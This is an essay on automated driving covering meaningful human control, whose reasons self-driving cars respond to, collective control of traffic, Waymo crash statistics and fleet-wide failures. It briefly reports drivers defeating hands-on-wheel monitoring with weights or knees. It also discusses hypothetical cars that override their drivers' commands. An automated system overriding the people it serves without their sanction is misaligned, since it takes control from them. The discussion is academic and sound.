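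Driver monitoring tries to make sure that the person is still supervising. The interviewed drivers' Teslas checked for hands by measuring force on the steering wheel. Some drivers defeated the check with weights or their knees, and one said that his hands usually stayed on the wheel when he nodded off, so the car did not detect that he was asleep. A camera aimed at the driver's eyes is harder to fool, but it has to trigger a response in time to prevent a crash. The camera inside the Uber that killed Herzberg recorded the operator looking down, but the video was useful only to investigators afterward.

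Eye tracking can miss a driver's inattention. Plant managers used to make operators write down instrument readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a driver can look at the road for an hour without paying attention, and a camera that measures only where she is looking will record that she is supervising the car.

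## Meaningful human control and whose reasons the car follows

A person can sit at the wheel with her eyes on the road and still have little control over the car. Critics of autonomous weapons saw the same problem with soldiers. If a weapon picks its own targets and the operator only presses a button whenever a light comes on, a human takes part in every attack without really deciding anything. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from that debate. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the British campaign group Article 36 with putting it at the centre of the discussion.

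### From weapons to cars

Armed forces commonly require only that an operator be somewhere in the "kill chain", the series of steps that ends in an attack. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that this requirement is too weak, because operators often see only part of the situation, have little time to judge it, and tend to accept whatever the machine proposes.

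In *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*, a paper for the Dutch roads agency, the philosopher Santoni de Sio (2016) applied the idea to driving. He reasoned that although cars are not designed to kill, they may kill by accident, so some of the same worries apply. He thought a fully automated car could in principle stay under meaningful human control, but that the technology and law of the time made this difficult. He expected a human driver or supervisor to stay involved for another 10 to 15 years. Driverless taxis came sooner, though only within set service areas.

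### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to work out what such control requires so that engineers could design for it. They start from Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, which a person has when she acts from a mechanism that is her own and responds to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza mainly had in mind what goes on inside one person, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let the mechanism include machines, other people and the rules they work under. The mechanism that gets the woman to the dentist's then includes the taxi's software and the traffic law.

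The tracking condition requires a system to respond, in a way that people can verify, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie in between. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury follows the temperature and ignores the humidity. A car that tracks the speed limit slows down when the council lowers the limit, but not when the council repaints the signposts. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* presents tracking as a match between what the machine does and what its controllers have reason to want, which is more abstract than the causal link between controller and machine that engineers usually look for.

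The tracing condition adapts Fischer and Ravizza's demand that the mechanism be the person's own. It requires at least one person who helps to design or use the system to understand, or be able to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. This person must also understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The name comes from cases like that of a drunk driver who crashes. He may be incapable of driving properly at the time, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink.

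One person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Together, the two groups have all the necessary knowledge, but nobody is in a position to act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore see tracing as a way to make sure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, and to find out afterwards whom to blame.

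### A supervised Tesla and a driverless taxi

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. The car's sensors had failed to recognise the lorry. Tesla argued that the driver had not been monitoring the car properly, although the car had warned him several times to take the wheel.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that the driver controlled the car in a limited sense, because it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also intended to reach his destination alive, and the car failed to respond to that intention. It didn't detect the lorry. It also didn't detect that the driver was in no position to deal with it, so it never slowed down and pulled over. They say this design left room for "control gaps", because the driver could stop acting on his general intentions even though the car didn't reliably act on them for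 him.

Tracing may have failed too. A manufacturer can know its system's limits and still shift responsibility to drivers by having them accept terms and conditions. The driver may have known he was responsible but badly overestimated the car or his own ability to take over, in which case he met at most half of the tracing condition. The name "Autopilot" may have encouraged that mistake in 2016, and the driver may have had no training for this way of driving.

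The woman's driverless taxi needs a different test because nobody expects her to supervise it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think an automated car should always obey the traffic rules and sometimes follow the unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not an individual driver's interpretation of them. By that standard, the taxi does well at tracking if it goes to the address she typed, keeps to the speed limit and gives the cyclist as much room as people there expect. The fact that she can't make it tailgate would also count in its favour. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists could still satisfy the tracking condition if the city gave it a separate lane where it never met any.

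The taxi can satisfy the tracing condition even if she doesn't understand it, as long as someone else does. Waymo's decision to keep its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 may be a sign that it employs such people, since somebody there had to decide where the cars should drive. But the decision doesn't show that those people understood the cars well or would expect the blame for a crash.

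Knowledge can also fail to reach the person who needs it. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, cite the two Boeing Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had added a new automatic control system that the pilots did not know about. A car owner could be in a similar position after an overnight update to the car's driving software.

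### Why following the passenger's plan is not enough

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think that responding to someone's general plan is too weak a test of control, because a taxi that mounted the pavement to get past a queue would still be carrying out the woman's plan to go to the dentist's. She typed in only an address, but she also intends to arrive unhurt and not to run anyone over. Another weakness is that software can pass the test as easily as a person can. By Michon's standard, the software controls the steering, but the standard doesn't identify the humans who could answer for the result.

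They propose instead to ask how many of people's reasons a car responds to, and to put those reasons in order. They take the ordering from the philosophy of action, where one movement can have many correct explanations. A driver steers right because she means to leave the motorway, because she is going home, and because she wants an early night before work. The philosopher Al Mele called intentions about the present proximal and those about the less immediate future distal. Michael Bratman argued that distal intentions usually belong to larger plans, which help people coordinate what they do over time. Joseph Raz argued that rules guide action much as plans do.

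Mecacci and Santoni de Sio put all of these reasons on one "proximity scale". Intentions to brake or steer, which usually belong to whoever is driving, are nearest to the car's movements. Plans for a journey come next. The aims of designers, the laws that governments make and the values of a society are further away, and affect the car only by shaping the nearer reasons. Distal (further) reasons tend to be earlier and more complex than proximal (nearer) ones, but only their order matters, not the length of the delay. If somebody on Earth steered a vehicle on Mars, the signal would take about 14 minutes to arrive, but the intention to steer away from a crater would still be the most proximal reason.

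The scale explains how human control can increase while humans drive less. An old car responds perfectly to the steering wheel and brake, but if its driver dozes off, it does nothing to serve her intention to get home alive. A car that also responded to that intention would need more automation, and it would follow more of her reasons while she did less of the driving.

Two of their invented stories show how such a car might behave. Lucy distrusts automation and drives home manually through thick fog. When she is about to hit a wreck she can't see, the car swerves around it. John reaches the same spot with the automation on. He knows he ought to stop and help but wants to go home, so he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. The car disconnects both, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest.

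Lucy's car overrules one of her intentions in favour of another that she cares about more, while John's car overrules him for the sake of the crash victims and the law. If less driving means more human control in John's case, other people have the extra control and John has less. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio claim that a car under meaningful human control should respond to some of its driver's reasons and some of other people's, and that reasonable people may disagree about which. They say that they aren't necessarily campaigning for cars like John's.

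### A hurried passenger, a speed limit and a quiet street

Under their sample policy, a car responds to a proximal reason only if that reason doesn't conflict with a more distal one. Among the reasons that pass this test, it responds to the most proximal. Suppose the woman is late for the dentist. Her taxi can take a one-mile residential street with a limit of 25 miles an hour, or a two-mile route along the boulevard, where traffic averages 20. A man who lives on the residential street wants it quiet. The figures are invented.

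| What the taxi could do | Time | Speed limit | Resident's wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential street at 35 miles an hour | 1 min 43 s | Broken | Ignored |
| Residential street at 25 miles an hour | 2 min 24 s | Kept | Ignored |
| Boulevard | 6 min | Kept | Respected |

The rules settle whether the taxi may speed. The law is more distal than the passenger's wish to save 41 seconds, so the taxi keeps to 25. The rules don't settle which road to take, because that depends on whether the resident's wish counts as a relevant reason. If it doesn't, the taxi uses his street. If it does, his wish for years of quiet is more distal than her wish to be on time this morning, so the taxi takes the boulevard and she loses more than three and a half minutes. By the same reasoning, his preference alone would keep every passenger in a hurry off a public street.

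That result is hard to accept, and it shows that a reason's distance on the scale is a poor measure of its importance. People can also change a reason's place on the scale by describing it differently. The woman might answer that she is looking after her teeth for the next forty years, not just trying to be on time, which makes her reason at least as distal as his. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer their rules only as an example, and say that other policies could give individual freedom more weight. But any such policy needs a judgment about whose reasons matter and how much, which can't be derived from the scale.

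The council could decide the matter by closing the street to through traffic or leaving it open. The resident's wish would then affect the taxi's route only if it became law. This seems better than having software weigh his sleep against the passenger's appointment, although it makes his influence depend on the council.

### Behaving well by luck

Suppose the taxi's software never lets it exceed 25 miles an hour in this neighbourhood, and 25 happens to be the limit on every street, so the taxi never speeds. Then the council lowers the limit outside a school to 20, and the taxi keeps driving past at 25. It had complied with the old limit only by coincidence, because its software did not respond to the council's decisions.

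The tracking condition rules out this kind of luck because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a person knows something only if she believes it when it is true and would not believe it if it were false. Someone who watches a recording of last year's Wimbledon final, thinking it is live, may correctly believe that Federer has won this year, but she would have believed it even if he had lost. Similarly, a car meets the tracking condition only if it does what people have reason to want and would do something else if their reasons were different.

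A good record can hide the problem for a long time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that seemed to have learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but was really detecting the snow behind most of the wolves. A car might similarly learn to slow down for the trees and parked cars that often surround schools. It would seem to be slowing down for the schools themselves, but it would not slow down for a school on a bare road.

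A system can meet the condition without being perfect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept systems that work with probabilities, and think people will have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. The car also doesn't have to do all the responding itself, because the system includes people. If a Waymo employee changed the 25-mile-an-hour cap whenever the council changed a limit, the company and its cars together would track the council's reasons. They would respond more slowly than a car that read the signs, which matters if a new limit starts on a school day while the employee is away.

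### Good reasons and actual reasons

The woman may be hurrying because she thinks her appointment is at nine, when it is really at ten. Philosophers would say she has a motivating reason to hurry, because her belief moves her to do it, but no normative reason, because no fact counts in favour of it. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that researchers working on the tracking condition have confused the two kinds of reason, or have told engineers to follow people's intentions and plans. He thinks the condition has to concern normative reasons.

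His argument draws on theories of responsibility like Fischer and Ravizza's. People under manipulation still act on their own beliefs and desires, so they still respond to their motivating reasons. They lack control because they fail to recognise and act on the good reasons they have. He argues that a theory of control that borrows from these accounts should use "reasons" in the same sense.

If he is right, one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own examples is doubtful. They describe a commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack. In their view, the weapon satisfies the tracking condition because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. A car that raced past a school because its owner enjoyed the speed would seem to satisfy it too. If only normative reasons count, neither machine satisfies the condition. Including bad reasons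 fits the ordinary meaning of control better, since people can control things for bad purposes, but counting only normative reasons better fits the hope that a car under meaningful human control will be safe for others.

Veluwenkamp adds that the theory can't be neutral about ethics. Many consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, hold that everyone has the same reasons. On that view, the cyclist's safety would give the passenger, the engineer and the mayor the same reason to want the taxi to keep its distance. A taxi that did so would respond to all of them equally, so tracking couldn't help show which of them was responsible.

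Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, doubts that a car should follow only good reasons. He imagines a gambling addict who tells his car to drive him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. The trip is a terrible idea, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. As one remedy, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to define a "moral operational design domain", which sets out what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. This domain could forbid a car from driving across lawns except in an emergency, and from judging where its passengers want to go.

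Kozlovski's main objection is that good reasons often don't determine a single best choice, even within such limits. Raz's example is a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither is better, but they aren't exactly equal either, because then a slightly higher salary would decide the matter. The woman's three and a half minutes and the resident's quiet may compare in the same way, since saving her another ten seconds wouldn't obviously settle the choice between them.

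He therefore doubts that engineers can give every reason a proximity value, since there may be no common unit for measuring them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio could reply that they need only an order, not a unit. But an order would still settle which reason comes first, and there may be no answer to that. Kozlovski suggests that a system might detect such cases and hand them to a person, though he leaves the details to later research. A moving car has no time to hand over a decision about how hard to brake. The car could let the woman choose a road before setting off, but then she would be deciding how much traffic the resident has to hear.

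### When many people share control

The woman, the company's engineers and the council each control part of what the taxi does, because it would behave differently if any of them decided differently. But if an individual voter alone wanted a lower limit, the taxi would drive just as it does now. A car can therefore respond to society's reasons even though hardly any member of that society could change what the car does.

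Different people can also satisfy the two conditions. Suppose an engineer at the taxi company understands that the cars pass cyclists too closely and that people will blame her if someone is hurt. She warns her managers, who overrule her because wider gaps would slow the service. The taxi tracks the managers' reasons, and its behaviour traces back to an engineer who has the ability to change it but not the authority. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want someone who is able to prevent harm, but they define tracing only by what that person understands. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that people's responsibility match their ability and authority to control the system.

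In *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, the philosopher Scott Robbins objects that people use the phrase as though its meaning were obvious, and he shows how much each of its three words leaves open. In the taxi, the "human" might be the woman, the engineer or a council member, and "control" might mean stopping one car or changing them all. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the phrase a much more definite sense than campaigners did, but they deliberately leave open whose reasons are relevant. Two people can therefore accept the theory and disagree about whether the taxi should use the quiet street.

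In 2023, Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp shifted attention from blame to safety. They deny that automated machines create responsibility gaps, which are harms for which it seems someone should answer although nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. They argue that either nobody is to blame or the blame falls indirectly on people such as designers and regulators. The real danger, in their view, is a "control gap", which exists when a machine has so much less control over what it does than a responsible person would have that its risks are unacceptable. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the term differently, to describe intentions that neither the driver nor the car is carrying out.

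Under Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's definition, a taxi has a control gap if it drives unsafely, for example by often passing cyclists too closely, even if the company's chief executive accepts all the blame. If it drives safely enough, there is no gap, even if no passenger or council can influence it. The definition is useful for deciding whether to allow the taxi on the road, but it doesn't help someone who complains that she has no say in how it drives.

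### Measuring the two conditions

By 2021, according to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, researchers had begun building frameworks to quantify what affects meaningful human control in automated vehicles. Much of this measurement concerns the driver. Takeover times, for example, show whether a driver can do her part, but not whether the car follows anyone's reasons. Suryana and colleagues came closer to measuring tracking by comparing how Teslas braked with what their drivers had wanted. But they relied on the drivers' memories and had no data from the cyclists and residents outside the cars.

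A direct test of tracking would change one reason at a time. Suppose, again with invented figures, a city lowers the limit on 100 streets and a fleet's cars slow down on 97 of them. On another 100 streets the city puts up new signs with the old limit, and the cars slow down on 2. The difference, 95 percentage points, measures how well the fleet tracks speed limits. The same fleet might score zero for residents' wishes about noise. To combine the two scores, somebody would have to decide how much noise matters compared with speed, which raises Kozlovski's problem again.

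Tracing is even less suited to averages, because the same person has to both understand the system and feel responsible for it. In George and colleagues' 2026 steering experiment, the drivers felt responsible after hearing that the automation might fail, but feeling responsible for a system doesn't mean understanding it. Suppose a survey covered ten engineers who understand a car's limits but feel no responsibility for its crashes, and ten drivers who feel responsible but don't understand its limits. Half of the group would meet each part of the condition. Those two percentages alone would look moderately reassuring, even though none of the twenty people met both parts.

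## Collective control over traffic and road deaths

When a council lowers the speed limit outside a school, it relies on thousands of drivers to notice the new sign and slow down, and some won't. If all the traffic consisted of driverless taxis, the council would only need a few companies to add the new limit to their software. No passenger could then speed past the school, so the council's decision would have more effect than it does on human drivers. Automation that drives better than people could therefore leave individuals with less control over driving and the public with more.

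But safer streets alone don't show that the public has gained control, because a company can make them safer without asking anyone.

### What software does to a traffic rule

The philosophers Sparrow and Howard (2017) point out in *When human beings are like drunk robots* that cars running the same software "will effectively have the same driver". An engineer who adds a rule to that software changes how all of those cars drive at once. Driving schools have to teach people one at a time, and the police catch only some of the drivers who ignore what they learned.

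Software can guarantee only what the car itself does. Waymo requires everyone on board to wear a seat belt, but Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found at least one unbelted occupant in five of the 33 crashed Waymos that had people inside. Engineers also have to turn vague rules, such as keeping a safe distance from cyclists, into exact numbers, and so decide something the public left open.

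A company can also change a whole fleet with one update. In December 2023, two Waymos in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart because both misjudged how it would move while being towed at an angle. About a month later, Waymo had updated the software in every car. Two years later, it recalled its software again because some cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Nobody can use a software update to correct all the human drivers who illegally pass school buses.

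Finally, software can coordinate cars. Sparrow and Howard expect central services to spread traffic over the road network, and cars to travel in close convoys that brake simultaneously. Cars might also bid against each other in an electronic auction to cross a junction first. Carmakers and governments would have to agree on common standards so that different companies' cars could communicate. The auction would also need rules about money, or people who could afford higher bids would wait less at every junction.

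### Two roads into town

Coordinating routes can make everyone better off in a way no driver could manage alone. Suppose everyone in a suburb drives into town at the same time each morning by one of two roads. One is a long detour that always takes 60 minutes. The other is short but narrow, and its travel time is 60 minutes multiplied by the share of cars that use it. The economist Arthur Pigou described a similar pair of roads in 1920.

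If 80% of the cars take the short road, it takes 48 minutes, so anyone on the long road can save 12 minutes by switching. People keep switching until everyone is on the short road, which then also takes 60 minutes, so nobody can save time by changing roads.

If a share $x$ of the cars takes the short road, the average time in minutes is

$$T(x) = 60(1-x) + 60x \cdot x = 60(1 - x + x^2),$$

which is lowest when $x$ is one half. Half the cars then spend 60 minutes on the long road, the other half spend 30 on the short one, and the average is 45. Nobody is slower than before. But everyone on the long road would rather switch, because one more car on the short road would get there in barely more than 30 minutes. If they were all free to switch, the short road would fill up again, so the gain lasts only if something keeps half the cars off it.

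This is the best case for the claim that people can gain collective control by giving up individual control. The commuters lose their choice of road, but that choice was worth very little because both roads took an hour. Together they can cut the average to 45 minutes, which none of them could have done alone.

The commuters still have to decide who takes the long road. If everyone alternates, each person averages 45 minutes. The town could instead put a toll on the short road. If everyone thinks half an hour is worth $5, a $5 toll makes the two roads equally attractive when the traffic splits evenly. But a commuter who pays it is no better off than under free choice, because the half hour she saves is worth exactly $5 to her. The commuters benefit only if the town spends the toll money on something they want.

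A company that carried only some of the commuters would find the even split hard to achieve. Suppose it carries 40% of them, and the rest drive themselves by the short road. To save its passengers the most time in total, the company should send half of them by the long road. The short road then carries 80% of the cars and takes 48 minutes. The company's passengers average 54 minutes, while everyone else takes 48. Both groups save time on average, but those outside the scheme save twice as much, so passengers have a reason to leave it. A rule covering every car would remove that reason, and normally only a public authority can make one.

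The town's residents have collective control over the traffic if they vote for the even split and can vote to end it. If one company carried everybody and imposed the same split for its own reasons, the traffic and the 45-minute average would be the same, but the residents would have had no say in the split.

### How often driverless cars crash

Road safety is the main benefit that supporters of driverless cars promise. The evidence for this benefit has grown quickly, but nearly all of it concerns Waymo. The rates below are crashes per million miles.

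| Study | Driverless miles | Crashes counted | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| | | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| | | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Serious enough to report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
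| | | Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, using police records and leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Its percentages imply that its cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, and that human drivers would have had about 58. Both figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

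Waymo also raises the human injury rate because federal researchers estimate that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would be 74% lower instead of 82%. Waymo's researchers published an earlier comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025. Waymo says the study found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

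Teoh and his colleagues did their study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. The study is a preprint and relies on Waymo for the number of miles driven, but the researchers decided themselves which crashes to count. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal government, so the three researchers read the descriptions and asked whether "a reasonable person" would have told the police. Of the 736 crashes, which involved several companies, they left out 577 as too minor. Sixty-four of the remaining 159 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

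The two studies use very different human benchmarks. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues find 1.27. Their figure covers the whole urban area and isn't adjusted for unreported crashes. Waymo's injury crash rate in the city was 76% below even that lower figure, so the choice of benchmark affects the size of its advantage there but not whether it has one. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than human drivers', but that figure comes from only two crashes.

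The improvement also varies with the type of crash. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes at intersections, against an expected 404, but 88 rear-end crashes, against an expected 169. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos hit the car in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Waymos were also hit from behind 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance. The study counted three crashes with cyclists, too few to show whether Waymo was better or worse. Waymo's larger dataset shows 9 injury crashes with cyclists, against an expected 65.

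### What the crash figures leave open

No other company publishes enough mileage data to calculate a comparable rate, so the results may not hold for Tesla or Baidu. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the kinds of crash that all reporting companies have, but this can't show how often they crash. The results also may not hold for Waymo everywhere, because its cars drive only on urban roads that it has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), and none of the cities in the comparison gets much snow.

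The human drivers in these comparisons include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is right for predicting what would happen if Waymos replaced ordinary traffic, but it doesn't show how the cars compare with a sober person who is watching the road. Waymo's newer cars explain little of the difference. In a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models.

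Empty cars explain some of the drop in injury crashes. In the institute's study, 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. But Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes did.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Human drivers in the institute's study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would have about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and the driverless Waymos had none. But a car as dangerous as the average human driver would have about a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance.

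Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles to compare deaths. At the institute's rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo reports about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so at most about three were fatal. Average human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15% of the time. The much larger fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, because speeding, drinking and distraction contribute to both, but the figures don't yet establish that deaths have fallen.

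More traffic could cancel some of the benefit. Sparrow and Howard cite an estimate that people who can't easily drive today might add up to 14% to total mileage. Waymo argues that total mileage would have to increase by more than 80% before crashes went up, which understates its case. If every car crashed a fifth as often as cars do now, people would have to drive five times as far, a 400% increase, to have as many crashes.

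### Whether people should still be allowed to drive

If driverless cars are safer by as much as these figures suggest, people who insist on driving expose others to an avoidable risk. Sparrow and Howard conclude that driving should eventually become illegal. They accept that people may have a right to risk their own lives, but think they have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who haven't agreed to it. Once driverless cars are safer for third parties, they argue, human drivers will be "the moral equivalent of drunk robots", because their driving will add an unnecessary risk. The public already objects to such risks on the road, which is why it supports laws against drunk driving.

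Sparrow and Howard are concerned with the danger a driver poses to others, but the crash figures also include injuries to people inside the car and crashes that somebody else caused. The pedestrian figure may be the most relevant. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 that human drivers would have had.

Sparrow and Howard consider the objection that the public has never demanded speed limiters, although these would also save many lives. They reply that a limiter seems to take something away from the driver, whereas a driverless car offers her something new. That may explain why people would be less forgiving of someone who refuses to use a driverless car than of someone who refuses a limiter. But it doesn't explain why driving yourself would be wrong if driving without a limiter is permissible, since both impose an avoidable risk on other people.

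Sparrow and Howard also recognise that a self-driving car could be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers, because a small number of young or reckless drivers cause most deaths. Careful drivers who gave up the wheel would then run a higher risk so that others could be safer. Someone who judges policies by their total effects would accept this, but a follower of Kant might refuse to trade one person's safety for another's. Sparrow and Howard expect the technology to improve so quickly that the problem won't last long. If it did last, they think governments should choose the policy that saves the most lives.

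A ban may not be the only way to remove the extra risk. A person could keep driving a car that braked or steered for her whenever she was about to hit someone. If such a car were as safe for others as a driverless one, her decision to drive would not put them at any extra risk. Existing systems are far from this safe. According to Waymo's summary of the evidence, automatic emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which make up only about a quarter of all crashes.

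Sparrow and Howard's argument also assumes that people can travel without driving. A drunk man can usually take a taxi home, but a farmer who lives hundreds of miles from the nearest driverless service would be stuck without his truck. He still needs to drive, so their argument doesn't justify banning him from driving until he can get an affordable driverless car. Sparrow and Howard expect a gradual change, partly because people keep their cars for about ten years. Governments might first require new cars to drive themselves and have no manual option, or forbid manual driving in cars that can drive themselves.

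Human driving could also disappear without a ban. Sparrow and Howard think that insurance will be cheaper for people who give up the option to drive, and that cars will be cheaper to build without steering wheels. If a parliament bans driving after a public debate, the public has used collective control to take away individual control. The roads may be just as safe if premiums rise until hardly anyone can afford to drive, and drivers will have lost just as much individual control, but the public won't have made that decision.

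### Who should choose whom a car saves

A car may occasionally be unable to save everyone in a crash. In 2017, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller asked whether each owner should choose what her car does in such cases (a "personal ethics setting") or whether all cars should share one mandatory setting. They defended the mandatory setting, even for people who would never willingly buy a car that might sacrifice them.

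Their reasoning resembles the case of the two roads. Suppose that in one kind of crash, a car can save either its only occupant or two people in its path. Suppose also that each year everyone has a one-in-a-million chance of being the occupant and a two-in-a-million chance of being in the path of someone else's car. With these invented figures, a woman's yearly chance of dying in such a crash, in millionths, depends on the settings as follows.

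| | Other cars save the most people | Other cars protect their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Her car saves the most people | 1 | 3 |
| Her car protects her | 0 | 2 |

Each person is safer if her own car protects her, whatever other people choose. But if everyone makes that choice, each faces a risk of 2, when they could all have had a risk of 1. An informal agreement probably wouldn't hold, since anyone could lower her own risk by quietly changing her setting. Gogoll and Müller conclude that a mandatory setting is in people's own interest.

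But people differ in how much they walk, cycle and drive. Suppose a man who goes everywhere by car has only a 0.5-in-a-million chance of being in another car's path. His risk is 1 in a million if all cars save the most people and 0.5 in a million if they all protect their occupants, so the mandatory setting makes him worse off. A cyclist who never uses a car benefits most from it. To persuade the man, Gogoll and Müller would have to appeal to fairness as well as self-interest.

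The main argument for personal settings is that reasonable people disagree about the moral choice of who should live. A father might want his car to protect his daughter above all, while an old man travelling alone might prefer it to save a stranger. Patients can choose their medical treatment according to their own values, so perhaps passengers should be able to choose their car's settings in the same way. However, a patient who refuses an operation mainly risks her own life, whereas a passenger's setting could kill a pedestrian who never agreed to it. It would also be strange to ask taxi passengers to make such a choice at the start of a ride.

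*Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* (2022) argues for a hybrid of the two options, drawing on research into how the way choices are presented affects what people choose. *No ethics settings for autonomous vehicles* rejects both, arguing that programming a car to choose one human life over another does serious moral damage. But a car without such a setting still has to do something. If it always brakes in a straight line, its engineers have avoided comparing lives, though whoever is straight ahead still bears the risk.

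In 2021, Germany's parliament passed a law on autonomous driving that forbids cars to weigh one life against another by personal characteristics, such as age. The law doesn't settle every dilemma, and Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, writes of its "(non-)regulation" of them. German voters still have some collective control because a later parliament could change the rule, whereas they would have had none if carmakers had privately agreed on the same rule.

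### Safe, predictable and publicly chosen

People who say that automation will bring traffic under control may mean that fewer people will die, that cars will behave more predictably, or that the public will decide how cars behave. Any of these can happen without the others. A software update can make cyclists safer without any public decision, and a council's vote to raise a speed limit may lead to more deaths. A driverless fleet would carry out that decision more reliably than human drivers would.

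Predictable cars aren't always safer either. Sparrow and Howard expect driverless cars to predict each other easily, because they can share their plans. But human drivers also watch for cues such as gestures or a crying child in the back seat, and a driverless car gives them none. In early trials, most collisions happened when a driverless car surprised the people around it by stopping.

People can also take advantage of a driverless car's predictability. If everyone knows that the car will always give way, drivers can cut in front of it and pedestrians can step into the road. Replacing the remaining human drivers would stop the cutting in, but pedestrians could still stop a driverless taxi whenever they liked. This would give them a good deal of control over the taxi and leave its passengers with less control over when they arrive.

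Crash statistics can miss an automated car's effects on other drivers. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car, because police records don't count an untouched car as part of a crash. A Waymo could therefore confuse two other drivers into hitting each other on a city street without raising its crash rate.

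When software carries out decisions more reliably than human drivers do, whoever makes those decisions gains control. The public gains control when a legislature changes a speed limit, but a company gains it when the company decides how gently its cars brake.

### When every car makes the same mistake

Human drivers make more mistakes than automated cars, but they mostly make them separately, while cars that share software can all fail at once. Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless taxis, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down on any given evening. If the breakdowns are independent, about one taxi stops each evening and few people notice. If a shared fault causes them all, all 1,000 taxis stop together about once in three years and none stop on other evenings. Both cases average one breakdown per evening, but the shared fault leaves 1,000 stationary cars obstructing traffic at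 the same time.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request for confirmation first. This check made sense for one car at one broken light, but during the outage so many cars sent requests at once that the workers fell behind, and cars waited at intersections with their hazard lights flashing. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but the delays added to the congestion and Waymo suspended the service until the next day.

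More than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan one evening in 2026 because of what the police called a "system malfunction". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger saw a message on the car's screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed an SOS button, was told that help was on its way, and eventually got out without help. Others were afraid to leave their cars. The police reported no injuries, so a count of injury crashes would not include the incident.

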